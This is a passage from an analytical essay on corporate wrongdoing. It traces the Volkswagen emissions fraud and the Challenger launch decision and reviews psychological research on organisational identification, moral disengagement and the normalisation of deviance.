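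In July 2012 the engineers explained this separately to two supervisors, one responsible for engine development and the other for quality and product safety. They brought a document showing how the software worked, and both men told them to destroy it. The head of engine development had joined Volkswagen only the previous October. He had taken no part in the original decision and could have blamed his predecessors, but he chose to continue the concealment.

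The engineers then changed the software so that the car started in road mode and switched to test mode only when it recognised a test. To make recognition more reliable, they added a check on the steering wheel's angle, because nobody needs to steer a car on rollers. Some employees again raised concerns and asked for a decision from someone more senior. In April 2013 the same head of engine development approved the new function.

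Volkswagen released a software update in about 2014. It installed the update in new cars and later added it to older ones when their owners brought them in for maintenance. Employees told customers and regulators that the update would improve the cars, but it also made the emissions cheating more precise.

### False explanations, 2014–2015

In March 2014, Volkswagen employees learned of a study by West Virginia University for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation. The researchers had measured emissions from three cars as they were driven on the road. Two were Volkswagens with the defeat device, and their emissions were up to about 40 times the limit. CARB and the EPA began to ask why.

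Volkswagen's engineers formed a task force to prepare answers, and supervisors decided to hide the device while appearing to cooperate. In late April the task force briefed the supervisor responsible for product safety, who had been told about the software in 2012. Prosecutors allege that the engineers warned him that the company might have to buy back 500,000 cars. They also allege that he wrote a memorandum in May predicting that the authorities would look for a defeat device, and that an executive passed it on for Winterkorn to read, though this does not show whether Winterkorn did.

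On 1 October 2014, Volkswagen employees told CARB that the high readings came from driving patterns and technical issues. According to Liang's indictment, the company's own tests had confirmed the American results by December, but the employees who presented those tests still blamed other causes. Early in 2015, Volkswagen recalled cars for a software update that was supposed to fix the problem. Liang admitted that the update reduced NOx in some cars but left the defeat device in place. The partial improvement may have made the false explanations more believable.

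CARB continued testing. Its spokesman, Stanley Young, told Kim and Kerley that Volkswagen had offered different causes "in meeting after meeting" while CARB's laboratory kept getting the same result (*How Volkswagen Fooled Regulators Around the World*, 2015). Audi had more success in March 2015, when its employees assured CARB that the 3.0-litre engine did not have the same problem and CARB approved the 2016 models the next day.

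Emails quoted in Liang's indictment show the 2.0-litre team running out of excuses. In April 2015 one employee wrote that the team just needed "a plausible explanation", and in May another wrote, "We need a story for the situation!" In June an employee warned that the team must stop CARB from testing one of the earliest cars, and in July another wrote that "creativity" would be helpful.

The regulators then threatened to block the 2016 models. On 27 July employees briefed supervisors at Volkswagen's headquarters in Wolfsburg. Prosecutors allege that Winterkorn was present, that the presentation made clear how the company was deceiving the regulators, and that he agreed to a plan of "partial disclosures" that would keep the software secret. On 5 August two employees met a CARB official in Michigan and again did not mention the software.

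### The admission and the deleted files

CARB met with Volkswagen again on 19 August in El Monte, California. Two days earlier, prosecutors say, the executive Oliver Schmidt wrote in an email that a colleague should stay away so that the colleague "would not have to consciously lie". If the email is genuine, the people preparing for the meeting understood that hiding the device would mean lying. On 18 August supervisors approved a script that kept it hidden.

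At the meeting in El Monte, an employee ignored the script and told CARB that some cars treated their exhaust differently on the dynamometer and on the road. No one at Volkswagen had told American regulators this before. The company's statement of facts does not name the employee, but according to dpa-AFX, the first Volkswagen employee to admit the fraud to American authorities was a former department head, one of the four managers convicted in Germany in 2025. If he was the employee at the meeting, he had taken part in the deception he revealed.

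On 3 September a supervisor formally admitted to the EPA and CARB that the 2.0-litre cars had a defeat device, but gave the false impression that he had not known about it. The EPA announced the violation on 18 September. On 2 November Volkswagen still denied that the 3.0-litre cars, which used an Audi engine, contained any forbidden software. Audi did not concede that they did until 19 November.

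Between the El Monte meeting and the formal admission, Volkswagen's American lawyers prepared a legal hold, an instruction to preserve documents. An in-house lawyer in Germany told engineers that the hold was coming and that they should check what documents they had. Several took this as advice to delete documents before the hold took effect. At least two employees also asked people at IAV to delete files. A senior supervisor obtained a hard drive of emails from another supervisor's office and later asked his assistant to throw it away.

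About 40 employees of Volkswagen and Audi deleted thousands of documents. Employees who had never met the lawyer heard about the advice from others. The company later recovered many of the files.

### Who did the work and what they knew

Work on the defeat device was spread across several Volkswagen departments and at least two other companies, although Volkswagen executives at first blamed a "couple of software engineers", according to The Register's *VW Dieselgate engineer sings like a canary* (2016). The evidence of what people knew is better for some groups than for others.

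The software developers in Volkswagen's engine department discussed cycle-beating openly from May 2006, and those who briefed the supervisors in 2006 and 2012 could explain exactly what the device was for. What each programmer knew is less clear, because the published evidence does not list who wrote which part of the code, and someone who worked on a small part might not have been told its purpose.

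Test engineers who worked directly on the device had to know what it did. Volkswagen assigned Liang to calibrate it by adjusting its settings until it recognised the American drive cycles. In 2006 and 2007, engineers from Volkswagen and IAV test-drove cars in California and elsewhere in the United States to check whether the software was working. According to his indictment, Liang was still helping to test it in September 2013, when a colleague wrote that if a test went well, the function was "probably truly watertight".

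The supervisors are the group whose knowledge of the cheating is best documented. Four men in turn ran engine development for the Volkswagen brand for most of 2005 to 2015, and the company's admission that supervisors knew of the cheating covers all four. Each new head had a chance to stop it. The supervisor responsible for product safety had known since at least 2012, even though his job included dealing with defects in cars already on the road.

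Some of the staff who dealt with regulators worked in Germany, and others worked in a Michigan office that prepared the applications to the EPA and CARB. Some of them knowingly gave false answers. But prosecutors say only that the conspirators "caused" an employee of the American subsidiary to submit the applications, which leaves open whether that employee knew they were false. There is also evidence that the office kept information from colleagues. According to the US Department of Justice, Schmidt wrote in April 2014 that nobody else in the American subsidiary knew about the university study and that "we want to keep it that way".

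**The outside suppliers** included IAV, which Volkswagen half owned and which depended on Volkswagen as its largest customer. In November 2006 an IAV engineer agreed to help design the device and prepared the documents for the software change. By 2008 at the latest, an IAV manager knew the device's purpose. He told his employees to keep working on it and had them send Volkswagen's requests about it through him. In a statement about its plea agreement, IAV (2018) emphasised that the Justice Department considered its role minor. Its role may have been minor compared with Volkswagen's, but the manager acted deliberately.

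Bosch made the cars' engine computers. In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues analysed about 900 versions of the computers' software and found a possible defeat device in more than 400, according to CarNewsCafe's *International Team Reveals Mechanisms of VW, Fiat Software Emissions Defeat Codes*. They reported "strong evidence" that Bosch had created the code and that Volkswagen had then enabled it. Carmakers did this by entering particular settings. Bosch's role is harder to judge because the code can show who probably wrote it, but not what Bosch's employees believed Volkswagen would do with it.

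### Motives and missing evidence

The benefit to the company is well documented. Volkswagen wanted to sell diesels in America, Audi wanted to preserve luggage space, and in August 2015 the supervisors wanted approval for the 2016 models. There is much less evidence of private gain. Prosecutors alleged that the conspirators meant to "unlawfully enrich VW and themselves", but the events they cited concern certificates, sales and secrecy, not bonuses or promotions. This does not rule out career ambition, since people seldom put it in writing.

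Motives probably also changed over time. In 2006 an engineer who refused to cooperate would have put the project at risk, and perhaps his own job. By 2015 anyone who had helped could expect to be investigated, so lying and deleting files protected the individual as well as the company. We therefore cannot infer from the lies of 2015 why the same people agreed to cheat in 2006.

The engineers who objected in 2006 would be the most useful witnesses on this point, but the statement of facts does not give their names or reasons. They may have been persuaded, been afraid, or thought the decision belonged to their superiors once they had raised the matter. We also do not know who first suggested using Audi's software, or how many people understood what it did.

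The German trial, which lasted almost four years, did not fill all these gaps. The presiding judge, Christian Schütz, said that some witnesses had deliberately given false or imprecise evidence, partly because they had been involved themselves. He also said that other people had played key roles and that prosecutors had not charged all of them.

The motives of the employee who spoke out at El Monte are also unclear. The employee may have acted out of conscience. But CARB was close to finding the device by then, and admitting the fraud may have seemed safer than being caught in another lie.

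## How identification and loyalty lead to wrongdoing

Psychologists studying other companies have found that employees who identify more strongly with their employer are, on average, only slightly more willing to do wrong for it. Neither the investigators nor the courts measured how strongly anyone felt about Morton Thiokol or Volkswagen.

### How membership can lead to misconduct

The usual explanation comes from social identity theory, which the psychologist Henri Tajfel and his colleagues developed in the 1970s. Tajfel thought that people's idea of themselves comes partly from the groups they belong to and how much they value belonging to them. Blake Ashforth and Fred Mael applied this to employers in *Social identity theory and the organization* (1989), where they described identification as "a perception of oneness with a group of persons". The argument from identification to wrongdoing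 has three steps.

Employees first come to see their membership in the organisation as part of who they are. According to Ashforth, Harrison and Corley (2008), in *Identification in Organizations*, they must think of themselves as members, value the membership and have feelings about it. Being employed there is not enough. What happens to the organisation then affects them personally. For example, when the press attacked the Port Authority's image as a humane organisation, its members felt angry and disappointed.

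He then adopts the organisation's goals and values as his own. Ashforth and colleagues consider this typical but not inevitable, since someone can feel part of a company whose aims are unclear or conflicting. They add that an identity influences what people do only when it is relevant to their situation. The same man may think of himself mainly as an engineer when he is at a test bench, and mainly as a Volkswagen employee when he faces a regulator.

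Lastly, people who identify with a group begin to care less about harm to outsiders. People whose self-respect depends partly on their group want it to compare well with others, and this leads them to favour insiders over outsiders. Conroy, Henle and colleagues (2017), in *Where there is light, there is dark*, describe this wish to see one's own group as superior as a basic part of the theory. Chen, Sheldon and colleagues, who study collectivism (the habit of putting the group before oneself), argue that concern for others depends on who the others are. Collectivists should therefore be less willing to cheat for themselves and more willing to cheat for their organisation.

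In *When Employees Do Bad Things for Good Reasons*, Umphress and Bingham proposed that identification can indirectly lead people to lie even when they think lying is wrong, by making it easier to overlook the moral content of the act. Psychologists usually call this moral disengagement.

The theory can be written as a change to the amoral calculator's sum. Suppose that a fraud would bring the company a gain G, that there is a probability p of discovery, and that discovery would cost the company L. The fraud would do harm H to outsiders and leave the employee himself with a net gain g, which may be negative. He goes ahead if

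g + w(G − pL) > vH

where w is the weight he gives to the company's interests and v the weight he gives to outsiders. In the amoral calculator's version, an employee looks only at g, so w and v are both zero. Identification is supposed to raise w and, with the help of excuses, to lower v.

In this version, identification doesn't always favour wrongdoing. The manager in the earlier example could save his company $10 million at a one-in-ten risk of a $50 million fine. On average the company gains $5 million, so a higher w makes him more willing. If the risk is three in ten, the company loses $5 million on average, and the more he cares about it, the more reason he has to refuse. Identification should therefore produce wrongdoing mainly among people who think the company will get away with it, or who don't think about discovery at all.

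Identification may also work against wrongdoing for a different reason. *Feeling Identified vs. Behaving as Such*, a study of Chinese employees, started from the same theory and predicted that identification would make people behave better, because they would want to belong to a company they could be proud of. Researchers can derive both this prediction and the opposite one from the theory, so they need data to decide between them.

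### Measuring identification and willingness

The standard measure of identification is a set of six statements that Mael and Ashforth published in 1992. Employees rate how far they agree with each one, usually on a scale from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7. They include statements about sharing in the organisation's successes, taking criticism of it as a personal insult, and usually saying "we" rather than "they" when talking about it.

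Umphress, Bingham and Mitchell wrote the standard measure of unethical pro-organisational behaviour, which also has six statements. In one, the employee agrees or disagrees that he "would exaggerate the truth" about the company's products to customers if it would help the organisation. Others describe hiding damaging information from the public, not refunding a customer the company accidentally overcharged, and giving an incompetent colleague a good reference so that another employer will hire him.

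Most of the questionnaire's statements are worded "I would", so they record what people think they would do. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Unethical pro-organizational behavior and actors' work attitudes, behaviors, and performance* that researchers use the scale to measure either this willingness or actual behaviour. The acts it describes are also fairly small. Someone who would keep quiet about an overcharged customer might be horrified at the idea of deceiving a government for nine years or risking seven lives.

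### Identification and returning favours

Umphress and colleagues predicted that employees who identified strongly with their employer would in general be more willing to do wrong, and that the link would be stronger among those who believed in repaying good treatment. To test this, they surveyed hundreds of workers in two field studies, and they linked identification to wrongdoing among people who held that belief.

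Their first prediction failed, and only the second held. Payne (2023), in *Doing Bad Things for Good Reasons*, quotes their conclusion that strong identification "alone does not predict unethical behavior". This surprised them, according to the BYU Marriott School of Management, where Bingham worked. They had expected, for instance, that a community activist employed by a manufacturer proud of its community work would be more likely to cut corners for the company.

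Statisticians call a link that depends on another factor in this way an interaction, and it can be written as a regression:

U = b₀ + b₁I + b₂R + b₃(I × R) + e

U is the person's willingness to do wrong for the organisation, I is identification, R is how strongly the person believes in reciprocity, and e is everything the other terms leave out. The product I × R allows the effect of identification to depend on that belief. If identification goes up by one point, willingness changes by b₁ + b₃R.

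As an example with invented numbers, suppose that R is zero for a person with average reciprocity beliefs, b₁ is 0.05 and b₃ is 0.20. For someone one point above the average on reciprocity, each extra point of identification goes with 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25 points more willingness. For someone one point below, willingness changes by 0.05 − 0.20 = −0.15 points, so the more he identifies with the company, the less willing he is. For an average person the change is only 0.05, which is close to zero, so a researcher who ignored reciprocity could easily conclude that identification did not affect anyone's willingness.

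The result has two possible explanations. Bingham explained reciprocity as an obligation to do something nice in return "if the company does something nice for me". An employee who lies for this reason is returning past kindness and need not expect anything more. Umphress and colleagues raised the possibility that he is hoping for a future reward. The questionnaire can't separate the two motives, because a person who believes in returning favours probably also expects other people to return them.

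### Competition and the average result

Later researchers did find a direct link between identification and unethical behaviour. *Relaxing Moral Reasoning to Win* (2016), by Mo Chen, Chao Chen and Oliver Sheldon, reported two survey studies and one experiment with an invented scenario, drawn from China and the United States. Employees who identified more strongly with their organisation reported more unethical behaviour on its behalf, and moral disengagement accounted for at least part of the link.

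The link was also stronger among employees who thought their company faced tough competition. As Payne summarises the reasoning, people who identify with a company have more to lose when its survival is in doubt, and they also have a better excuse for wrongdoing. This is plausible, but employees could also lose their jobs if the company fails, so fear may explain some of the effect.

Payne's own survey of professional workers cast doubt on the idea that identification predicts unethical pro-organisational behaviour, though it did confirm that moral disengagement is associated with such behaviour. Because single studies disagree, the average over many of them is more informative. Dadaboyev, Paek and Choi (2024), in *Do gender, age and tenure matter when behaving unethically for organizations*, combined 31 samples with 8,861 participants in total and found an average correlation of 0.188 between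 identification and the behaviour, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.125 to 0.251.

A correlation of 0.188 is small. Its square is about 0.035, so differences in identification account for about 3.5% of the differences in willingness. It can also be put in terms of people. If both measures follow the usual bell curve, the chance that someone who is above the median in identification is also above the median in willingness is

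½ + arcsin(r)/π

which for r = 0.188 comes to 56%. If the two were unrelated, it would be 50%.

Even this figure includes an upward correction. Questionnaires measure attitudes imperfectly, which makes the correlation between two attitudes look weaker than it is, so researchers divide the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two questionnaires' reliabilities. In a survey of 252 employees of a Chinese textile company, *Investigating When and Why Psychological Entitlement Predicts Unethical Pro-Organizational Behavior* reports a raw correlation of 0.28 between identification and willingness. The reliabilities were 0.81 and 0.90, so the corrected value would be 0.28 / √(0.81 × 0.90), or about 0.33. That is well above the average, but it comes from only one company.

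Dadaboyev and colleagues found a stronger link between identification and wrongdoing among men than among women. Neither age nor length of service significantly affected the link. This is some reason to be careful about arguing that James Liang's three decades at Volkswagen show what loyalty did to him. Long service might still make people identify more with a company, but apparently it doesn't make that identification more likely to lead to wrongdoing.

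Identification is also more strongly linked to good conduct than to bad. Conroy and colleagues cite a 2015 meta-analysis in which it had an average correlation of 0.41 with desirable attitudes at work and 0.29 with desirable behaviour. If a company tried to prevent fraud by making its staff care less about the company, it would probably lose more than it gained.

*A Meta‐Analysis of Employee Unethical Pro‐Organisational Behaviour* (2026), the newest and by far the largest review, covers 410 studies and 140,808 participants. It separates factors that attract employees to an organisation from factors that put them under stress. Both were associated with more wrongdoing on the organisation's behalf. Identification better explained the link with attraction, while moral disengagement better explained the link with stress. Employees who like their company and employees who feel squeezed by it may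 therefore commit the same wrongdoing for different reasons.

### Loyalty or self-interest

*The Role of Self-Interest in Unethical Pro-Organizational Behavior* (2024), another meta-analysis, posed a more serious challenge to the loyalty explanation. It compared attitudes and traits that should predict this behaviour if people do it mainly to help their employer with those that should predict it if they do it mainly to help themselves. The average correlation, ignoring plus and minus signs, was 0.09 for the first group and 0.33 for the second. Seven of the eight predictions based on self-interest were correct, compared with two of the eight based on helping the employer. The paper proposed changing the definition of the behaviour to allow for both motives.

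The textile survey supports the same conclusion. Psychological entitlement, the belief that one deserves more than others whatever one has done, had a correlation of 0.74 with willingness, compared with 0.28 for identification. Identification still played a part, because the link between entitlement and willingness was stronger among people who identified with the company. An entitled employee who sees the company's success as his own has another reason to lie for it.

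I don't think this shows that most people who break rules for a company are secretly selfish. Someone who admits on a questionnaire that he thinks he deserves more than other people may also be readier to admit that he would lie to a customer, because he is willing to say unflattering things about himself. A colleague who would lie just as readily, but cares what the researchers think of him, will score low on both entitlement and willingness to lie. Part of the 0.33 may therefore reflect frankness. Frankness would not inflate the result for identification in this way, because there is nothing embarrassing about being proud of one's employer.

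Still, the comparison rules out a simple version of the loyalty theory, in which the most devoted employees are the most dangerous and selfish employees endanger only the company. A manager trying to predict who would falsify a test result would learn more from knowing how much employees wanted status than from knowing how devoted they were to the company.

### Experiments on cheating for a partner or a group

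Some researchers give people a chance to cheat, because surveys can't show what people would actually do. In *The Collaborative Roots of Corruption* (2015), Ori Weisel and Shaul Shalvi put people in pairs. The first player rolled a die in private and reported a number. The second player saw that report, then also rolled in private and reported a number. If the two reports matched, each player received that number in euros, so two sixes earned them six euros each. Otherwise, neither received anything.

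Honest players would match one time in six, or about 17% of the time. The pairs reported a match about 82% of the time. People who rolled twice for themselves reported one about 55% of the time, so working with a partner increased cheating considerably. When lying could benefit only the other player, players reported a match about 42% of the time.

These percentages include genuine matches. If q is the share of failed rolls that players turned into false matches, the reported rate is 1/6 + (5/6)q. That makes q about 78% for the pairs, 46% for people working alone, and 30% for those whose lies could earn money only for a stranger. The last figure is the most relevant to employees who gain nothing themselves.

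This may not be loyalty, however. The partners had no history together and would probably never meet again. In the main version, both also made money, and a player who lies to get six euros may be glad to have a partner to share the blame. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* reports another experiment, which separated commitment from the money. Honesty oaths reduced dishonesty, but commitment to another individual had no effect on it.

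People may be more likely to cheat when they have a good excuse than when they see someone else cheat. *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment* compared the effect of having a dishonest partner with that of knowing that cheating would also benefit a charity at no cost to the player. The charity had the larger effect. Players could still help themselves while telling themselves that they were doing good. Anyone who falsifies a report to save colleagues' jobs has a similar excuse.

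Margarita Leib and colleagues combined the results of such experiments in *Collaborative Dishonesty* (2021), a meta-analysis of 87,771 decisions by 10,923 people. Lying increased as the task went on, and participants lied more when their partners lied, when more money was at stake, and when their lies did not hurt a third party. That last result limits how far we can apply the dice games to Challenger or Volkswagen. Lying in most of the games only takes money from a research budget, while bad decisions in these two cases harmed astronauts, car buyers and anyone who breathed the exhaust.

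In *Blind Loyalty?* (2016), John Angus Hildreth, Francesca Gino and Max Bazerman report nine studies of how loyalty to a group affects cheating. In some studies the participants were members of student fraternities or study groups, and in others the researchers first prompted people to think about loyalty. The more loyal participants usually cheated less. The researchers thought this was because pledging loyalty to a group made people think about ethics. But when the groups were competing hard, the more loyal participants cheated more.

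This finding would be important because it suggests that loyalty is harmless or even useful until the group feels threatened. But Harvard concluded in 2023 that Gino had committed research misconduct in four papers, and revoked her tenure in 2025. She has denied falsifying data. *Blind Loyalty?*, which she wrote with two co-authors, is not one of the four, so Harvard's conclusions neither discredit nor clear its data. The paper should be given little weight until someone has checked the original files or repeated the experiments.

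The idea that competition matters doesn't depend on Gino's paper, because Chen, Chen and Sheldon reached a similar conclusion about employees without her involvement. But her paper is the main experimental evidence here that loyalty can make people more honest, so the doubt about her work leaves a gap in the evidence for that claim.

### Weaknesses of the evidence

Most of the surveys rely on employees to report both their feelings about the company and their own misconduct. Some will hide what they have done. Others may agree with whatever statement they are reading, which creates a correlation between any two questionnaires, especially when people fill in both at one sitting. In the textile survey, employees rated their identification and their willingness to do wrong at the same time, but had rated their entitlement two weeks earlier. Answering both at once should have inflated the link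 between identification and willingness more than the link between entitlement and willingness, yet the link with identification was much weaker.

A survey also can't show whether identification or wrongdoing came first. Li and colleagues cite research proposing that someone who has lied for a company may feel proud of having helped it and identify with it more as a result. This could plausibly have happened at Volkswagen, where engineers spent years on the same deception. If so, some of their attachment to the company in 2015 was a result of the fraud rather than a cause. The scenario experiment by Chen, Chen and Sheldon gives better evidence about cause and effect, but it asked people what they would do in an imaginary company.

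The biggest problem is probably that people don't always do what they say they would. It is easier to say that one would exaggerate a product's merits than to do it in front of a customer, perhaps with a colleague listening. Some people who tick "agree" would lose their nerve, while others who are sure they would refuse would give in under pressure. Ashforth and colleagues therefore treat behaviour as only a probable result of identification. Their example is an accountant who falsifies the books, against her principles, because a manager pressures her.

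### The company or the team

The word "organisational" may also lead researchers to focus on the wrong group. An engineer spends his days with a dozen colleagues and one boss, and may hardly think about the company as a whole. In *Back to the Future* (2024), Ashforth and Mael looked back on their 1989 article and wrote that they would now put less emphasis on the organisation and more on other targets of identification, "because they often matter even more".

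In the textile survey, differences between the 24 teams accounted for 63% of the variation in the 252 employees' willingness to do wrong. Individual differences in identification with the company could account for about 8%, the square of 0.28. Knowing an employee's team would therefore help far more in predicting his answers than knowing how he felt about the company. The differences between teams may not reflect loyalty, however, because the members of a team might share a manager who expected such behaviour, or do the kind of work in which exaggeration is normal.

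Loyalty to a boss may be particularly hard to resist. *Unethical Pro-organizational Behavior and Positive Leader–Employee Relationships* (Bryant and Merritt, 2019) found that employees who got on well with their leader were more willing to do wrong for that leader's benefit. Employees with a strong moral identity, meaning that being moral was central to how they saw themselves, were less willing in general, but a good relationship with the leader raised their willingness as much as it did everyone else's. By contrast, a 2019 study by Wang that Payne describes found that a strong moral identity weakened the link between an employee's sense of exchange with the employer and wrongdoing on the employer's behalf. Perhaps people find it easier to stick to their principles when a company asks for a favour than when a person they like does, though two studies are not enough to be sure.

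A boss's interests can also conflict with the company's, for instance when a manager hides a failure from his own superiors. Sun, Shi and Wang (2022) surveyed 578 people in three waves for *Re-examine the influence of organizational identification on unethical pro-supervisor behavior*. They proposed that employees who identified with the company would be less willing to act unethically for their supervisor in such cases, because they would feel an obligation to the organisation he was damaging. They also expected this effect to be weaker in companies where employees saw a lot of favouritism.

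The Volkswagen supervisors who ordered the destruction of a document in 2012 may have been protecting the company, but they were also protecting themselves from it. An engineer who went along with them out of loyalty to his department would have been acting against what turned out to be Volkswagen's interests. Caring mainly about the company would have given him good reason to report the order to more senior managers.

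### Evidence from Challenger and Volkswagen

To show that identification motivated people in these cases, we would ideally know how each of them felt about the company before the decision, and compare participants with colleagues who had the same orders and pay but refused. Nobody collected such data, and asking the participants now would be of little use, because they know how things turned out and some have been on trial.

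Private notes or messages from the time would be the next best evidence, if they showed someone arguing from the company's interests with no need to impress anyone. Evidence that people did more than they had to, without an order and against their own interests, would also help. The published record has very little of either kind. The "we" in a Volkswagen employee's 2015 message that "we need a story" is weak evidence of identification. Mael and Ashforth's questionnaire asks about that pronoun, but almost everyone who works in an office writes "we" about a shared problem, including people who dislike their employer.

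In the Challenger case, the most suggestive evidence is Jerald Mason's remark to Robert Lund about putting on his management hat. It fits the theory well, because Lund was both an engineer and a manager, and he changed his recommendation after Mason asked him to think as a manager. But the exchange is also consistent with Lund simply obeying his boss. Lund himself gave a third explanation, that he had been unable to prove the launch was unsafe.

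The opponents of the launch cared about Thiokol too. When Roger Boisjoly warned in 1985 that Thiokol might lose the motor contract because of the seals, he was appealing to the company's interests to argue that it should take the danger more seriously. If he and Mason identified with Thiokol equally strongly, then they disagreed because they viewed the risk differently, which is the p in the formula above. Identification can't explain why Mason thought the seals would probably hold while Boisjoly feared that they wouldn't.

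Both companies faced the competition that Chen, Chen and Sheldon thought important. Thiokol had a contract to protect, and Volkswagen wanted to overtake Toyota. This is consistent with the loyalty theory, but a calculating or frightened manager would also have felt the pressure.

As far as we know, engineers at IAV, the outside firm that worked on the defeat device, did much the same work as Volkswagen's own engineers. This is rough evidence that people did not need to think of Volkswagen's successes as their own to help with the fraud. IAV's engineers may have been loyal to IAV, which needed Volkswagen's business, or to the manager who told them to carry on. Or they may have had no strong feelings about either company and done the work because it was their job.

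## How a harmful practice comes to look acceptable

An engineer who feels little loyalty to a company may still help it do harm if the work has come to seem ordinary. Psychologists have tried to explain this by how individuals think about their own actions. Sociologists have looked at groups, whose standards can slip over several years without anyone deciding to lower them.

### Excuses

Albert Bandura, the psychologist who developed the theory of moral disengagement, thought that people usually avoid doing wrong because they would reproach themselves for it. But this restraint works only when something activates it, so someone can hold good principles and still not apply them to what he is doing. Bandura listed eight ways people do this.

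People can make a harmful act look acceptable by giving it a worthy purpose, calling it by a harmless name, or comparing it with something worse. They can hide their own part in it by holding a superior responsible or spreading the responsibility over a group. They can also ignore or play down the harm, blame the victims, or think of the victims as less than human.

Of the ways a harmful practice comes to look acceptable, giving it a harmless name is the easiest to find in the two cases. In July 2015, when the Volkswagen team needed another false explanation for the regulators, an employee wrote that "creativity" would be helpful, which made lying sound like a talent. Thiokol was less blatant, but it also played down the harm when it called the gas leaks of January 1985 "not desirable but … acceptable", even though a leak past both rings could destroy the shuttle.

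Brian Russell placed the responsibility on someone else when the Rogers Commission asked why he had drafted reasons for closing the O-ring problem. He answered, "Because I was asked to do it." On the evening before the launch, responsibility was so divided that it is hard to say who held it. Kilminster would not recommend launching against his engineers' advice, and Hardy would not launch against Thiokol's advice. After Thiokol's managers changed their recommendation, Hardy could think of the decision as theirs, while they could tell themselves that NASA had the final say.

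The other excuses are harder to document. The Siemens manager who defended bribes as in the company's interest gave a clearer moral justification than anything on record from Thiokol or Volkswagen. There is also no sign that anyone despised the astronauts or the car buyers. Bandura wanted to explain all inhumane conduct, including cruelty to people the offender can see, but engineers who never meet the people they endanger have less need to think badly of them.

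Remarks like these are weak evidence of what someone was thinking. Russell was answering a question after seven people had died, and he may simply have been describing what happened.

Surveys of employees give the theory firmer support. Payne disagreed with Chen, Chen and Sheldon about identification with an employer, but both studies found that moral disengagement was associated with wrongdoing on the employer's behalf.

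However, agreeing that a lie is excusable is close to saying that one would tell it, so these surveys may partly be measuring the same attitude twice. The theory can explain wrongdoing only if people excuse an act before they commit it, and the surveys seldom show whether they do so then or only afterwards, when they have a wrong to justify.

### Not noticing the moral question

People need no excuse for a decision if they do not notice that it has a moral side. Tenbrunsel and Messick (2004) argued in *Ethical Fading* that people often deceive themselves until the moral aspects of a choice "fade" into the background. Tenbrunsel and Bazerman (2020) add that such people act against their own values without realising it.

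Tenbrunsel and Messick named four things that help make a harmful practice look acceptable. One is euphemism, such as calling illegal accounting "aggressive," an example of theirs that the University of Notre Dame quotes. The others are a slide through many small steps, mistakes about cause and effect, and the difficulty of seeing a situation from any position but one's own. They concluded that ethics training does little good if it ignores self-deception, since an employee who has learned how to answer moral questions may not notice that he is facing one.

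Tenbrunsel has applied the idea to Challenger. The Dish's *Ethics In Business* (2011) quotes her argument that calling the launch a "management decision" helped to remove saving lives from consideration. In support, she cited a finding that more than 94% of people behaved ethically when they saw a decision in ethical terms, but only about 44% did when they saw the same decision in business terms. Unless the researchers assigned the frame, this doesn't show that the frame changes behaviour, since people who already want to behave badly may choose to call something a business decision.

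The University of Notre Dame's *Increasing Your Odds* also uses Challenger as its example, particularly Mason's request that Lund put on his management hat. The example is not clear-cut, because Lund had been treating the launch as an engineering question before the request, as had the engineers who opposed it. Boisjoly described a mortal danger in impersonal terms, saying that the forecast was "away from goodness" in the data, but he was right about the danger. Technical language doesn't have to hide what is at stake, and the demand that the engineers prove the seals would fail was probably the more damaging change that evening.

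At Volkswagen, the moral question was harder to overlook. A test engineer who joined the project later might have seen only a calibration problem, but the people who began it in 2006 had heard colleagues object explicitly.

### How NASA came to accept the damage

Neither excuses nor fading easily explains why dozens of careful people accepted damage to the O-rings for years, in front of reviewers whose job was to challenge them. In Vaughan's account, the engineers and managers who worked on the boosters came to accept the damage by studying it, not by ignoring it. She called this process the normalisation of deviance.

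According to Vaughan, the sequence was much the same each time. After a flight, engineers found damage nobody had predicted, and the group treated it as an increased risk. They then looked for the cause, fixed what they could, and used tests and calculations to work out how much damage the joint could tolerate. If the damage fell within that limit, they declared the joint an "Acceptable Risk", an official status that every part of the shuttle needed before it could fly. Once the shuttle had flown and returned, the group judged any new damage against what it had already accepted instead of against the original design.

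We can see this in the flight record. The designers had expected no hot gas to touch the rings, but once some rings had eroded, Thiokol used a test to argue that the joint could survive worse. In January 1985 gas got past two primary rings, a different kind of failure, and Thiokol accepted that too. Later that year Mulloy imposed a launch constraint, which formally recognised the increased risk. Each time he waived the constraint, NASA formally accepted that risk.

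The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Rogers Commission, thought the reasoning was wrong from the first step. *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto* (Allinson, 1998), a hostile review of Vaughan's book, repeats Feynman's comparison with a bridge. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load, the bridge has no safety factor, rather than a safety factor of three, because the beam was not supposed to crack.

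The safe returns were also less reassuring than they seemed. Feynman put the risk of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while NASA's managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If each flight carries the same independent risk p, the chance that n flights in a row all return safely is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The chance that all 24 flights before Challenger would be safe was 79% on Feynman's estimate and 99.98% on NASA's. Since the shuttle's safe record was quite likely on either estimate, it was weak evidence of which was right. Even if the risk had been 1 in 25 per flight, the chance of 24 safe flights would have been about 38%.

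Vaughan's *System Effects* describes three ways the warnings lost their force. Some were mixed, because a flight with damage was followed by one with little or none, and the engineers concluded they had solved the problem. Others were weak, because they came from circumstances that seemed unlikely to recur. The record cold spell before the January 1985 flight would have looked like one of these. Still others became routine, because recurring damage began to look like a sign that the boosters were working as expected.

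Diane Vaughan's account of how booster problems came to seem acceptable fits the early shuttle flights best. She writes that most launches had no booster anomalies, but from 1984 most of them did. By the summer of 1985, the engineer Roger Boisjoly was warning of a catastrophe, so at least one member of the group working on the boosters no longer shared its belief that the risk was acceptable.

### Schedules, rules and hidden information

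That shared belief is the first of Vaughan's three causes. It formed easily because the shuttle was a new kind of vehicle and NASA planned to reuse it. Everyone expected returning parts to need repairs, so damage by itself did not seem alarming.

She calls the second cause the culture of production. During the Apollo programme, NASA's engineers had learned to insist on rigorous testing and numerical data. In the 1970s the agency had to persuade a reluctant Congress to pay for the shuttle. It promised a "space bus" that would fly many times a year and cover much of its own cost by carrying satellites. This promise made cost and schedule part of everyone's work. NASA also gave more of the work to contractors, and it needed many rules and forms to supervise them.

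According to Vaughan, these demands affected people before they consciously weighed anything. The group could not easily stop flying for months to study a problem that the shuttle seemed to be surviving. Following every procedure also reassured its members that they had done all they could for safety. Schedule pressure mattered most when the danger was ambiguous; NASA did halt flights when a threat was obvious, as with a cracked fuel duct in the main engine.

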